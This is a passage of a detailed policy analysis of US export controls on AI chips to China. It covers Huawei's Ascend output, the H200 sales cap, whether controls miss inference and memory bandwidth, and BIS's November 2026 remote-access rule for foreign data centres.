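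Factories that can make the processors aren't the main obstacle. SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, would have capacity for 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, and that Huawei needed at most 20,000 a month to make millions of Ascend dies. What Huawei lacks is high-bandwidth memory, which the United States stopped its suppliers from selling to China in December 2024. Epoch AI built its 2026 estimate by asking what memory Huawei could find for each type of chip:

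| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Ordinary, slower Chinese memory | 1.6 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Samsung stockpile and chips smuggled in 2025 | 3.2 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 4.0 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 4.0 |

Huawei responded to the shortage of HBM by giving the 950PR memory that Chinese factories can already make in bulk. It sells the 950PR for prefill and saves the HBM for the 950DT, which can do decode. The 950DT has only half the H100's processing speed but more bandwidth. If it sells for around $20,000, as Epoch AI guesses, it would give as much bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300.

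Huawei does somewhat better when measured by bandwidth. The chips in the table add up to about 3.9 million terabytes a second, which is equal to about 800,000 H200s, or about 8% of Nvidia's output if every Nvidia chip were a B300. Huawei's less mature software probably cancels part of this advantage.

Forecasters underestimated Huawei. In October 2025, IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* forecast that the whole Chinese industry would produce 167,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, or about 630,000 H100e. Epoch AI now expects more than that from Huawei alone. IFP was nearly right about the memory. It calculated that Chinese HBM would be enough for 275,000 Ascend 910Cs, and Epoch AI now estimates 240,000 similar chips. But IFP didn't foresee that Huawei would build half its chips without HBM. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumed 800,000 chips for 2025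 as a deliberately extreme case, double the highest public estimate. Epoch AI's central estimate for that year is now 800,000.

CFR's conclusion holds even though its numbers were low, because Nvidia grew too. CFR calculated that even if Huawei made two million Ascends in 2026 and four million in 2027, its output would fall from 4% to 2% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects Huawei to exhaust its foreign stockpile in 2026. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

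### The Institute for Progress's scenarios

IFP's scenarios compare what American and Chinese buyers would acquire from a single year's production, that of 2026. In the October report American companies make 6.89 million B300-equivalents, three-quarters go to buyers in the United States and the rest to its partners, and China gets only its own 167,000:

6,890,000 × 0.75 ÷ 167,000 ≈ 31

The American lead is therefore 31-fold if nothing is exported or smuggled. When IFP repeated the calculation for the H200 in December, it gave a range of 21-fold to 49-fold, because a Blackwell chip's speed depends on the number format. At 8 bits the lead is 21-fold. At 4 bits a B300 is three times as fast, while Huawei's chips are no faster. IFP assumes that 70% of American compute can use the 4-bit speed, which multiplies the American total by 2.4 (0.7 × 3 + 0.3) and raises the lead to about 50-fold.

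Unrestricted H200 sales would cut the American lead to between 4.0 and 1.3 at 8 bits, or between 6.7 and 2.1 at 4 bits. IFP gives the lower range for 4 bits at one point, which must be a mistake, because H200s can't calculate in 4 bits and the format can only help the American side. IFP's summary also gives the lowest figure as 1.2, but the body of the report gives 1.3.

These results depend on how much China buys. IFP assumed that Chinese companies would spend as much on H200s as it had expected them to spend on the B30A, and that the money would buy 70% as much compute. It also assumed that the Chinese government would add up to $15 billion in subsidies and that smugglers would bring in some Blackwells. In the mildest scenario for the B30A, China takes 26% of the chips Nvidia planned to make, the same as its share of Nvidia's revenue before the controls. With the 70% adjustment, that comes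 to about 790,000 B300-equivalents, or two million H200s. In the most extreme scenario, China takes 45% of the output of the entire American industry, including companies such as Google and Amazon, which normally rent out their chips instead of selling them.

Two million H200s was a good forecast of demand, since Chinese companies had ordered more than that by the end of December. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) put unconstrained demand at $40–50 billion, enough to buy 1.5 to 1.9 million chips at $27,000 each. But BIS then limited sales to less than half of two million, so even IFP's mildest scenario assumes more H200s than the rule allows.

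### The limit, the 250% figure and what arrived

CNAS calculated that the limit would let China buy the equivalent of nearly 900,000 H200s, counting AMD's MI325X, and IAPS put it at about 890,000. IAPS adds that this would raise China's total processing power by more than 250% over its "projected 2026 baseline", a term it doesn't define. That implies a baseline below about 356,000 H200s, which is far less than China's existing stock but close to CNAS's estimate that Chinese factories would make the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026. IAPS is therefore almost certainly comparing the imports with one year of Chinese production.

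The comparison with production is also out of date. CNAS averaged forecasts from SemiAnalysis and Bloomberg to get 390,000, and Epoch AI's newer estimate for Huawei is more than twice as high. On that estimate, the limit is about equal to one year of Huawei's output, so the imports would still roughly double the compute China adds in 2026.

The next table repeats IFP's calculation with Epoch AI's numbers. It scales Nvidia's 23 million H100e up to the whole American industry using IFP's figure for Nvidia's share (63%). It then allocates three-quarters of the total to American buyers and increases Huawei's output by half to account for other Chinese makers, as IFP did. The calculation ignores smuggling and assumes that sales to China don't reduce supply elsewhere. The last column multiplies the number of chips by 0.25, the earlier estimate of researcher copies per H200 if owners use 6% of their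 chips for research.

| H200s reaching China | Increase over the 1.8 million H100e in China | US lead in compute added in 2026 | Researcher copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | — | 21-fold | — |
| 89,000 (the most Nvidia's licensed sales to late October can represent) | 5% | 19-fold | 22,000 |
| 600,000 (reportedly in Hong Kong) | 33% | 14-fold | 150,000 |
| 890,000 (the BIS limit) | 49% | 12-fold | 220,000 |
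| 2 million (Chinese orders) | 110% | 8-fold | 500,000 |

Without any sales, the American lead is 21-fold rather than the 31-fold IFP expected, because Chinese output turned out about twice as large as IFP expected and American output only 40% larger. At 8 bits, every lead in the table would be roughly a third smaller. There could be nearly three times as many copies if the H200 runs large models as well as the H100 tests suggest.

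The American lead is also much larger in new chips than in chips already installed. By Zakaria's count, only a third of the compute Chinese companies can use was made in China. They imported, smuggled or rented the rest. If they had to rely on domestic production from now on, their share of the world's compute would fall from about 14% towards 4%. In favour of limited sales, CNAS argues that if American compute keeps tripling each year while exports to China stay fixed, the American lead will still grow, which would reduce the harm from the H200 but not remove it.

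### The argument from dependence and Huawei's revenue

Supporters hoped that the sales would keep Chinese developers on CUDA and deny Huawei the revenue it needs to improve its chips and sell them abroad.

If Huawei sold all 1.5 million Ascends at $20,000 each, which is a guess at the price of its best model, its revenue would be $30 billion. Chinese buyers would spend about $23 billion at Nvidia's planned price if they bought as many H200s as the BIS limit allows. If each H200 replaced an Ascend, Huawei would lose most of its AI chip business.

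IFP denies that H200s would replace any Ascends. Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand, so it would sell all of them whether or not Nvidia was in the market. Corvino's estimates support this. If inference demand in China grows fivefold in 2026, in line with global token use, meeting it will take about 950,000 more H100e running continuously, which is more than Huawei's entire output for the year. The prices Chinese buyers paid for H200 servers in October also point to a severe shortage.

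This argument is convincing about the number of chips Huawei sells, but less so about its profit on each. Huawei can charge more in a shortage, and a large supply of H200s would force it to lower its prices, leaving it less money for research and new factories. Nobody seems to have estimated the size of this effect.

IFP concedes in a footnote that software gives further support to the case for selling. Government offices and utilities that have to use Ascends contribute little to Huawei's software. DeepSeek's engineers could contribute a lot, and they would have more reason to do so if they couldn't get Nvidia chips. IFP answers that Beijing has already pushed DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips even though it owned Nvidia H800s, and that a training run failed as a result. If Beijing will do that while better chips are available, selling more of them won't protect CUDA. IFP also argues that good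 software would be of little use to Huawei without enough chips to run it.

IFP also replies that Beijing will protect its chipmakers whatever Washington does, by requiring state buyers and operators of critical infrastructure to use domestic chips. Janet Egan of CNAS likewise calls it an illusion that selling chips can trap China inside the American ecosystem.

The claim that Chinese output can't meet demand will weaken as Chinese memory makers expand. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. If SMIC already has spare capacity for processors, more memory would let Huawei make many more chips, and American sales might then take orders away from it. Epoch AI still expects Huawei to remain far behind, because by 2028 Nvidia's chips will get nine times as much compute as Huawei's from each gigabyte of memory, up from about three times.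 Even if Huawei smuggled ten times its domestic supply of HBM that year, Epoch AI estimates that it would reach only 11% of Nvidia's output. But the argument is about the Chinese market, and a company with a small share of the world's compute could still supply much of that market.

### Do H200s for China take chips from American buyers?

Sales can also change the balance by leaving fewer chips for American companies. TechInsights wrote in December 2025 that Chinese buyers would compete with existing customers while supply was tight, and that Nvidia might raise its prices enough to cover the 25% charge.

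How much compute the United States would lose depends on what the factories would have made instead. An H200 has one processor die and 141 gigabytes of HBM, while a B300 has two dies and 288 gigabytes, so two H200s use about the same materials as one B300. At 8 bits, two H200s together do about 4,000 trillion operations a second, compared with 5,000 trillion for the B300. When the factories are running at capacity, Nvidia's other customers therefore lose about 5 units of compute for every 4 that China gains, and considerably more if they use 4-bit arithmetic.

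IFP thinks Nvidia would be reluctant to give up Blackwell production to make Hoppers, because a wafer of Blackwells probably earns it more. In IFP's B30A scenarios, assuming a fixed supply of chips lowers the American lead from 4.0 to 3.3 when China buys 26% of Nvidia's output, and from 2.4 to 1.7 when it buys 45%. This effect is smaller than the effect of the sales themselves, but it isn't negligible.

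The loss from the chips Nvidia actually sold was probably close to zero, because its existing stock could easily cover those sales. To fill Chinese orders for two million H200s, Nvidia would have had to make about 1.3 million in addition to its stock, using materials that could have made about 650,000 B300s.

### What Beijing's refusal says about the predictions

Both sides in Washington expected China to buy the chips. The officials who approved the sales needed Chinese companies to buy enough H200s to stay dependent on CUDA, and their critics warned that hundreds of thousands of chips would go to Chinese laboratories. IFP considered that Beijing might block the purchases, but in October 2025 it predicted that China's restrictions on Nvidia imports would probably be short-lived or narrowed, because domestic makers couldn't meet demand. In December it noted that Beijing had not restricted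 the H200 and expected Chinese companies to buy it in large numbers.

Beijing then restricted the H200 too, and was still doing so in November 2026. IFP correctly predicted that Beijing would protect its own chipmakers but misjudged how much compute it would give up to do so. If the 600,000 figure is accurate, China left a third of its existing processing power in warehouses during a shortage.

Beijing's refusal of the H200 is some evidence for the case for selling it. If the imports did nothing to slow Huawei, Beijing would have had little reason to keep them out. Chinese officials apparently believed that the imports would cost domestic chipmakers orders, experience or software support, and they know more about those companies than anyone in Washington. However, Beijing also had other motives, including security fears and bargaining, and it may have been less worried about compute because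 Chinese companies could rent chips abroad.

The Chinese government's refusal also defeats the policy that the argument was meant to support, because American companies can't keep China dependent on their chips if its government blocks the purchases.

It is harder to say whether H200s would have replaced Ascends or added to them, because too few H200s arrived to test either view. A proper test would need data on Huawei's orders from a period when Chinese companies could buy both chips freely.

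Beijing also gave up less compute than the mainland figures suggest. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported in August that the American licences were understood to allow ByteDance and Tencent up to 100,000 H200s each, and that most of these had to stay outside the mainland. Chinese companies can still train and run their models on chips held there, and those chips don't compete with Huawei's for space in Chinese data centres.

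## Do export controls aimed at training chips miss inference?

Export controls aimed at training chips miss part of inference. BIS decides whether a finished AI processor needs a licence based on its processing power and performance density, not its memory bandwidth. Nvidia could therefore sell the H20, a good chip for running models, to China without a licence until April 2025. But the best chips for running large models also have fast processors, so the same thresholds keep them out of China. Since December 2024 the United States has also restricted the memory that Chinese chipmakers need. In November 2026 BIS began to restrict chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, again measuring them only by operations.

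### Somala's case

Somala argued in 2025 that the controls came from a period when developers improved models mainly by training bigger ones. The rules restricted chips based on their processing power and, in the first version, the speed of their links to other chips, both of which matter most for training. Generating an answer to a long input depends more on memory.

According to Somala, the processing power of graphics chips has roughly tripled every two years, while memory bandwidth has grown by a factor of only 1.6. At those rates, a chip four years behind has a ninth of the newest chip's processing power but about 40% of its bandwidth, so old chips lose their value for training much faster than for inference. He suggests that a chip one generation old might deliver 60–70% of the current generation's inference performance, which would keep China's stocks of A100s, A800s and H800s useful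 for years.

Export controls usually take one or two years to have their full effect, because buyers can keep using chips they already own, and the delay is longer for inference. China's chips are also scattered, because many firms bought them in 2023, during what Somala calls the "Hundred Model War", and later gave up on building their own models. Small, disconnected clusters are poor for training a leading model but adequate for running one.

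Both points have held up well. Nvidia had sold about 1.5 million H20s before the government blocked the chip. In 2026, Ant Group's engineers were still using H20s, in groups of only 32, to run a new model with 1.6 trillion parameters.

The 60–70% figure holds only for some kinds of work. On a single request, eight of the larger-memory H20s reached 71% of the B300's speed on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. With many agents, the B300 ran about eight times as many per megawatt as the H200, which is one generation older. Better software for the H200 would have to close most of that gap for the estimate to hold. Somala is worried about large numbers of automated researchers, and his figure looks much too high for those.

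### Does a 30-fold efficiency gain outweigh 15-fold less hardware?

Somala argues that efficient Chinese models can cancel out the controls. He supposes that the controls leave China with a fifteenth of the American hardware. He writes that DeepSeek's R1 costs about 27 times less to run than OpenAI's o1, rounds this up to 30, and concludes that China could run nearly twice as much inference as the United States.

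The assumed hardware gap is reasonable. By the estimates in the previous section, companies outside China have about six times the compute that Chinese companies can use, and the American lead in chips added during 2026 is about 21-fold.

The problem is the 27-fold efficiency gap, which appears to be a ratio of prices. OpenAI charged $60 for a million output tokens from o1, and DeepSeek charged $2.19 for R1. Prices include profit, so they are weak evidence about how many tokens each company's chips produce. Nobody outside OpenAI knows its markup over costs. If it was 1.8 times DeepSeek's, the real efficiency gap was 15 and China would only match the United States in inference. If it was 5.4 times DeepSeek's, the gap was 5 and China would run a third as much inference as the United States.

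Efficiency methods also spread. DeepSeek published its methods and released R1's parameters, so American operators could run the same model with the same methods. The SGLang developers did this in 2025 with DeepSeek-V3 and got more output per server from H100s than DeepSeek had reported from its H800s. Once both countries use a method, it multiplies both totals and the 15-fold gap returns. Somala partly accepts this, since he describes DeepSeek's gains as a continuation of a general fall in inference costs. He warns that Chinese laboratories could keep future methods secret, which would give them an advantage until others discovered the same methods.

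Some of these methods, including DeepSeek's compressed cache, also help faster processors more than slower ones.

Even if China permanently got 30 times as much output from each chip as American companies do, controls wouldn't be pointless, because China would also lose 30 times as much output for each chip it failed to get. This is more consistent with Somala's recommendation to tighten the controls than with the idea that efficiency cancels them.

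### What limits on processing still restrain

If the United States had kept its 2023 thresholds unchanged, they would still have restricted Chinese inference a good deal. A buyer limited to H20s needs about three of them to match one H100 on a large model, and three cost about $34,500. Nvidia planned to charge about $27,000 for an H200, which is at least as fast as an H100. So the thresholds made inference more expensive in China, although BIS hadn't designed them to.

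A slow processor also limits agents more than Somala expected. He reasoned that long inputs keep the work limited by memory. That is true when a model generates output, but agents mostly process input. By the earlier estimate, an H20 running a coding agent spends more time on prefill than on decode, even with most of the input cached. Automated researchers also need chips for experiments, which the H20 runs slowly.

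The government can also restrain inference by limiting how many chips can be exported, whatever their specifications. BIS did this in January 2026 when it capped H200 sales at half of American purchases. How much a cap restrains inference depends on the number chosen. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, according to licensing records that a House committee chairman released. That is almost everything the cap allowed. Tencent had approval for 150,000 and Alibaba for 75,000, though none of the chips had shipped by then.

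Another weakness of a cap is that it applies only to chips that need a licence. Until April 2025 Nvidia could sell China as many H20s as it could make. BIS's thresholds didn't cover the H20, so BIS needed another reason to require a licence before it could limit the number sold.

### How memory entered the rules

Early hardware controls concentrated on processors (Mondaq, *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*). On 2 December 2024, BIS extended them to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*. The HBM controls are in a new paragraph, 3A090.c, of the entry that also covers AI processors, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*.

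This rule directly limits Chinese inference, because memory is what Huawei lacks most. It would have had a greater effect if BIS had kept the plan secret. The Institute for Progress writes that the plan leaked nearly six months early and that Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's worth of HBM.

Because the rule left out HBM already packaged with a processor, a Chinese company in early 2025 needed a licence to import a stack of HBM but could freely import an H20 with 96 gigabytes of it.

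In April 2025 the government closed that gap for Nvidia's products with an instruction to the company that covered any chip with the H20's bandwidth. But the wording Nvidia disclosed included no figure that another chip designer could have used as a standard.

BIS set a numerical limit on memory bandwidth in January 2026. According to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second to qualify for case-by-case review. (HBM is a type of DRAM.) The bandwidth limit is 35% above the H200's 4,800 gigabytes a second.

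The bandwidth limit loosens the rules, since a chip that stays below it gets an easier review. It currently has little effect. Of the six chips compared earlier in this report, it excludes only the B300, whose TPP of 54,000 would exclude it anyway. The B30A is excluded by its processing power, although its memory is slower than the H200's. The limit would matter for a future chip with a modest processor and very fast memory. The basic thresholds, which decide whether a chip needs a licence, still ignore memory.

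### A bandwidth threshold or a packaging rule

In April 2025 the Institute for Progress proposed two ways to make the general rules cover inference. BIS could require a licence for any data-centre chip packaged with HBM that it already controls when sold separately, or it could add memory bandwidth as a third measure of a chip, alongside TPP and performance density.

The packaging rule is the simpler of the two, because BIS could reuse its existing definition of controlled HBM. The institute concedes that this rule would be less flexible. A chip with a little HBM would face the same requirement as one with a lot, and to adjust the rule for finished chips, BIS would have to add a new threshold or change the definition for separate memory too. The rule would also miss chips with other kinds of memory. Huawei's Ascend 950PR shows that a company can build a chip for prefill without HBM, and Chinese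 companies' orders for more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards show that they readily buy weaker products that comply with the rules.

A bandwidth threshold could cover every kind of memory, and BIS could raise or lower it as technology changed. But it would invite buyers to combine many small chips to match one restricted chip, as BIS feared they would in 2023. Two chips with 2 terabytes a second each have the same total bandwidth as one H20. BIS would probably need a second test, such as bandwidth per square millimetre of silicon, or a limit on total bandwidth per buyer.

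BIS would also have to decide which memory counts. The January 2026 limit counts only DRAM, but chips from companies such as Cerebras and Groq get most of their bandwidth from a different type of memory built into the processor. Such a chip could have very high bandwidth and still fall below a DRAM limit, so BIS would have to rely on a limit on processing power to control it.

Either proposal would cost Nvidia sales, about $16 billion in the case of the 2025 orders, and so would revive the argument about Huawei. Under a test in American regulations, which the institute quotes, a product counts as available from foreign sources if they offer comparable quality in large enough quantities to make the American control ineffective. The institute judged in 2025 that Huawei's Ascend 910C clearly failed on quantity. Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT has closed the quality gap in memory by matching the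 H20's bandwidth of 4.0 terabytes a second. But Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only about 320,000 950DTs in 2026, a quarter of the number of H20s that three Chinese companies ordered in early 2025.

### How much compute do Chinese companies rent abroad?

Thresholds for exports to China also don't cover a chip in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents. In October 2023 BIS required a licence to send advanced chips to other countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China. The rule didn't state whether selling that entity computing time counted. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then rose into the top ten importers of American AI chips, and data centres there supplied computing to customers in China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls such access "a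 path of least resistance" for companies that can't import the chips.

BIS added to the confusion in May 2025 by announcing that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan from the last days of the Biden administration to license AI chips worldwide. According to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, the announcement opened a way for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries to receive the chips themselves. On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance that these subsidiaries have needed a licence since November 2023, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). The guidance didn't require data centres to stop using chips they already had. NTD reported that nobody knew how many chips had been shipped in the meantime.

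Zakaria's estimate of about 1.03 million H100e is the best figure for rented compute. Even the low end of his range, 600,000, is nearly seven times the most H200s Nvidia could have sold under license through late October 2026. His central estimate is larger than the roughly 890,000 H200s that BIS would have let China buy.

If the estimate is even roughly right, the rules on renting affect China's inference compute more than the decision on the H200 did. Owners of rented chips are also more likely to keep them fully used than scattered owners inside China, because an idle chip earns no rent.

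### The remote-access rule of November 2026

BIS released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) for public inspection on 16 November, and the rule took effect three days later. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect before BIS collected comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. BIS's press release (2026) says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council ordered and wrote the rule, which is unusual for an agency to say about its own rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue it.

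The rule adds section 744.24 to the export regulations. Anyone who exports an advanced chip, or moves one abroad, needs a licence if they know it is going to a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The same applies to companies from Macau and from the other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule covers data centres anywhere outside the United States. BIS reviews licence applications case by case.

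BIS counts "linked data centers" together because the limit would be easy to avoid if each building counted separately. Linked data centers are sites networked to share resources, balance workloads or replicate data "as a unified whole". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises operators with several sites to check whether BIS would treat them as one.

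Lawyers describe the 12 million limit slightly differently. WilmerHale says BIS counts the combined access of all covered companies at a site, while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes compute provided to "a" restricted company and advises tracking it by customer group. If the limit applies to each company separately, ten unrelated Chinese tenants could together rent ten times as much from one operator as they could under a combined limit.

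A Chinese company can't avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore, because BIS looks at where the ultimate parent has its headquarters. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule also covers a data centre whose customer is from an unrestricted country but trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. The supplier has to get information about the data centre's checks on its customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide it, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about the prohibited use.

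The licence requirement continues after delivery. If a data centre bought its chips for European customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the limit, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs a licence. Operators that were already serving Chinese companies at that scale have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get one. If they don't, they "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition such an operator would be breaking. The threat is mostly to future chip orders, which should still matter to a company that wants to keep growing.

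BIS exempts computing that serves only "commercial recommender systems", the software that ranks products in online shops or videos on social media, because it doesn't consider them a comparable security threat. A system that generates new text, images or software doesn't qualify, and the supplier has to file a report with BIS. Katten found a passage in BIS's introduction under which operators serving recommenders would need a licence after 90 days anyway, and advises clients to confirm that the exemption is available. The exemption is also hard to police, because a customer could switch a chip from ranking videos to running agents in a day and the operator might not notice.

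Otherwise the rule treats training and inference the same. BIS says in its summary that the rule aims to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models, and in its fuller explanation that it also aims to stop them from running such models. A Chinese company that rents chips only to run agents faces the same limit as one that trains models.

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Recipients with American headquarters are exempt if the supplier reports each month. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies, but BIS's summary lists only the other five countries.

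### Small sites and the 50% test

The H200's TPP is 15,832, so the limit allows at most 757 H200s. Renting that many for a year would cost about $19 million at the $2.82 per chip-hour that IFP lists. They could train a model on the scale of DeepSeek's V3 in about five months, assuming that the training takes the 2.8 million chip-hours DeepSeek reported and that an H200 trains about as fast as an H800.

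Running agents is easier to spread across sites than training is. A company could rent 757 H200s at each of 50 unlinked sites and run separate agents at each. The sites wouldn't need to share work, so it is unclear whether BIS could treat them as linked.

BIS asserts that the older rule has required a licence since 2023 whenever a Chinese company bought the chips or remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing. By that reading, a site of 757 H200s rented entirely to ByteDance needed a licence all along. To avoid both tests, Chinese tenants would have to take less than half of each site and fewer than 758 chips. Spreading all of Zakaria's 1.03 million H100e this way would take about 1,350 unlinked sites holding two million H100e in total. Some companies may manage this on a small scale, but most of the renting would have to be licensed or stop.

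BIS's reading of the older rule may not survive a challenge. National Law Review mocks it as a retroactive prohibition, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions "significant but contestable". BIS has told companies that they should voluntarily disclose violations, but Katten recommends talking to a lawyer first.

### Twelve million TPP in different chips

Because BIS measures the rented computing in TPP, the limit allows very different amounts of memory bandwidth depending on the chip. The table shows how many of each chip it takes to exceed 12 million TPP and their combined totals.

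| Chip | Number of chips | Total memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Total memory (TB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | 223 | 1,784 | 64 |
| H200 | 758 | 3,638 | 107 |
| H20 (96 GB) | 5,068 | 20,272 | 487 |

Measured this way, a group of H20s at the limit has 5.6 times the bandwidth of the H200s and 11 times that of the B300s.

The difference in useful work is much smaller. If three H20s do as much inference on a large model as one H200, the 5,068 H20s equal about 1,700 H200s, or 2.2 times the number of H200s the limit allows. By the earlier estimates, the H20s would run about 23,000 researcher copies and the permitted H200s about 11,000, if every chip were fully used for this alone. The H20s would also cost nearly three times as much to buy. An operator would choose them only if it wanted to serve Chinese customers and couldn't get a licence for anything better.

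### Does the remote-access rule cover the H20?

The new section appears not to cover the H20. It applies to chips in entry 3A090, except for the paragraph on separate HBM, and to computers in the related entry 4A090. The H20 fits neither tier of 3A090, because its TPP is below 2,400 and its density is about 2.9. The Institute for Progress places it in 3A991 or 4A994, two less restrictive entries. According to WilmerHale, the aggregate is the sum of the advanced chips and listed equipment, so H20s presumably wouldn't count towards the 12 million either. If so, an operator in Malaysia could rent 5,068 or even 50,000 H20s to a Chinese company without a licence under this section. The new requirement for the five countries also covers only these advanced chips.

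The other restrictions on the H20 don't obviously fill the gap. As Nvidia described it, the April 2025 requirement covers shipments to China and the other embargoed countries and to companies headquartered there, so it would not cover shipments to a Malaysian owner. The supercomputer rule applies only when the chips themselves are going to an embargoed country.

Few H20s are likely to end up in such a data centre, since Nvidia told its suppliers to stop work on the chip in 2025. The gap matters more for future products. Nvidia or AMD could design a chip with the H20's processor and twice its memory bandwidth, and an operator in Southeast Asia could buy as many as it wanted for Chinese customers. BIS could respond quickly if it noticed. The National Law Review (2026) reports that the new section lets BIS require a licence by informing a company that specified items pose an unacceptable risk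 of ending up in a restricted data centre. BIS would again be relying on the kind of individual notice it used for the H20 in April 2025.

### Legal doubts and pending bills

The rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity fell outside the export regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over remote access. WilmerHale observes that this made it look as if BIS needed new legislation. A court might accept a condition on new chip exports more easily than a rule restricting what a foreign company does with chips it already owns.

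The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (Wise, 2026) lists a Senate version, S. 3519, but the bill had not become law when BIS issued its rule. The Institute for Security and Technology says the bill aims to bring some foreign use of computing located in the United States under export controls. The bill could therefore cover use that the rule leaves out. If a Chinese company rents chips in Virginia, the chips haven't been exported, so section 744.24 doesn't seem to apply.

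Congress became more interested in November because of Jensen Huang, who had resigned from Nvidia after admitting an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company. American officials suspected the former executive of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Megaspeed was a major Nvidia customer and already faced allegations that it had helped provide restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November, after Trump lobbied the directors. The same day, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its Entity List, which restricts exports to named companies. Nvidia has since announced that it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are.

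Members of both parties want to attach chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, with support from the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries. The bills under consideration are the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act, the MATCH Act and the BLADE Act. The revised AI OVERWATCH Act would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China and Chinese remote access to them. BIS would lose the case-by-case discretion it kept in November, at least for those chips.
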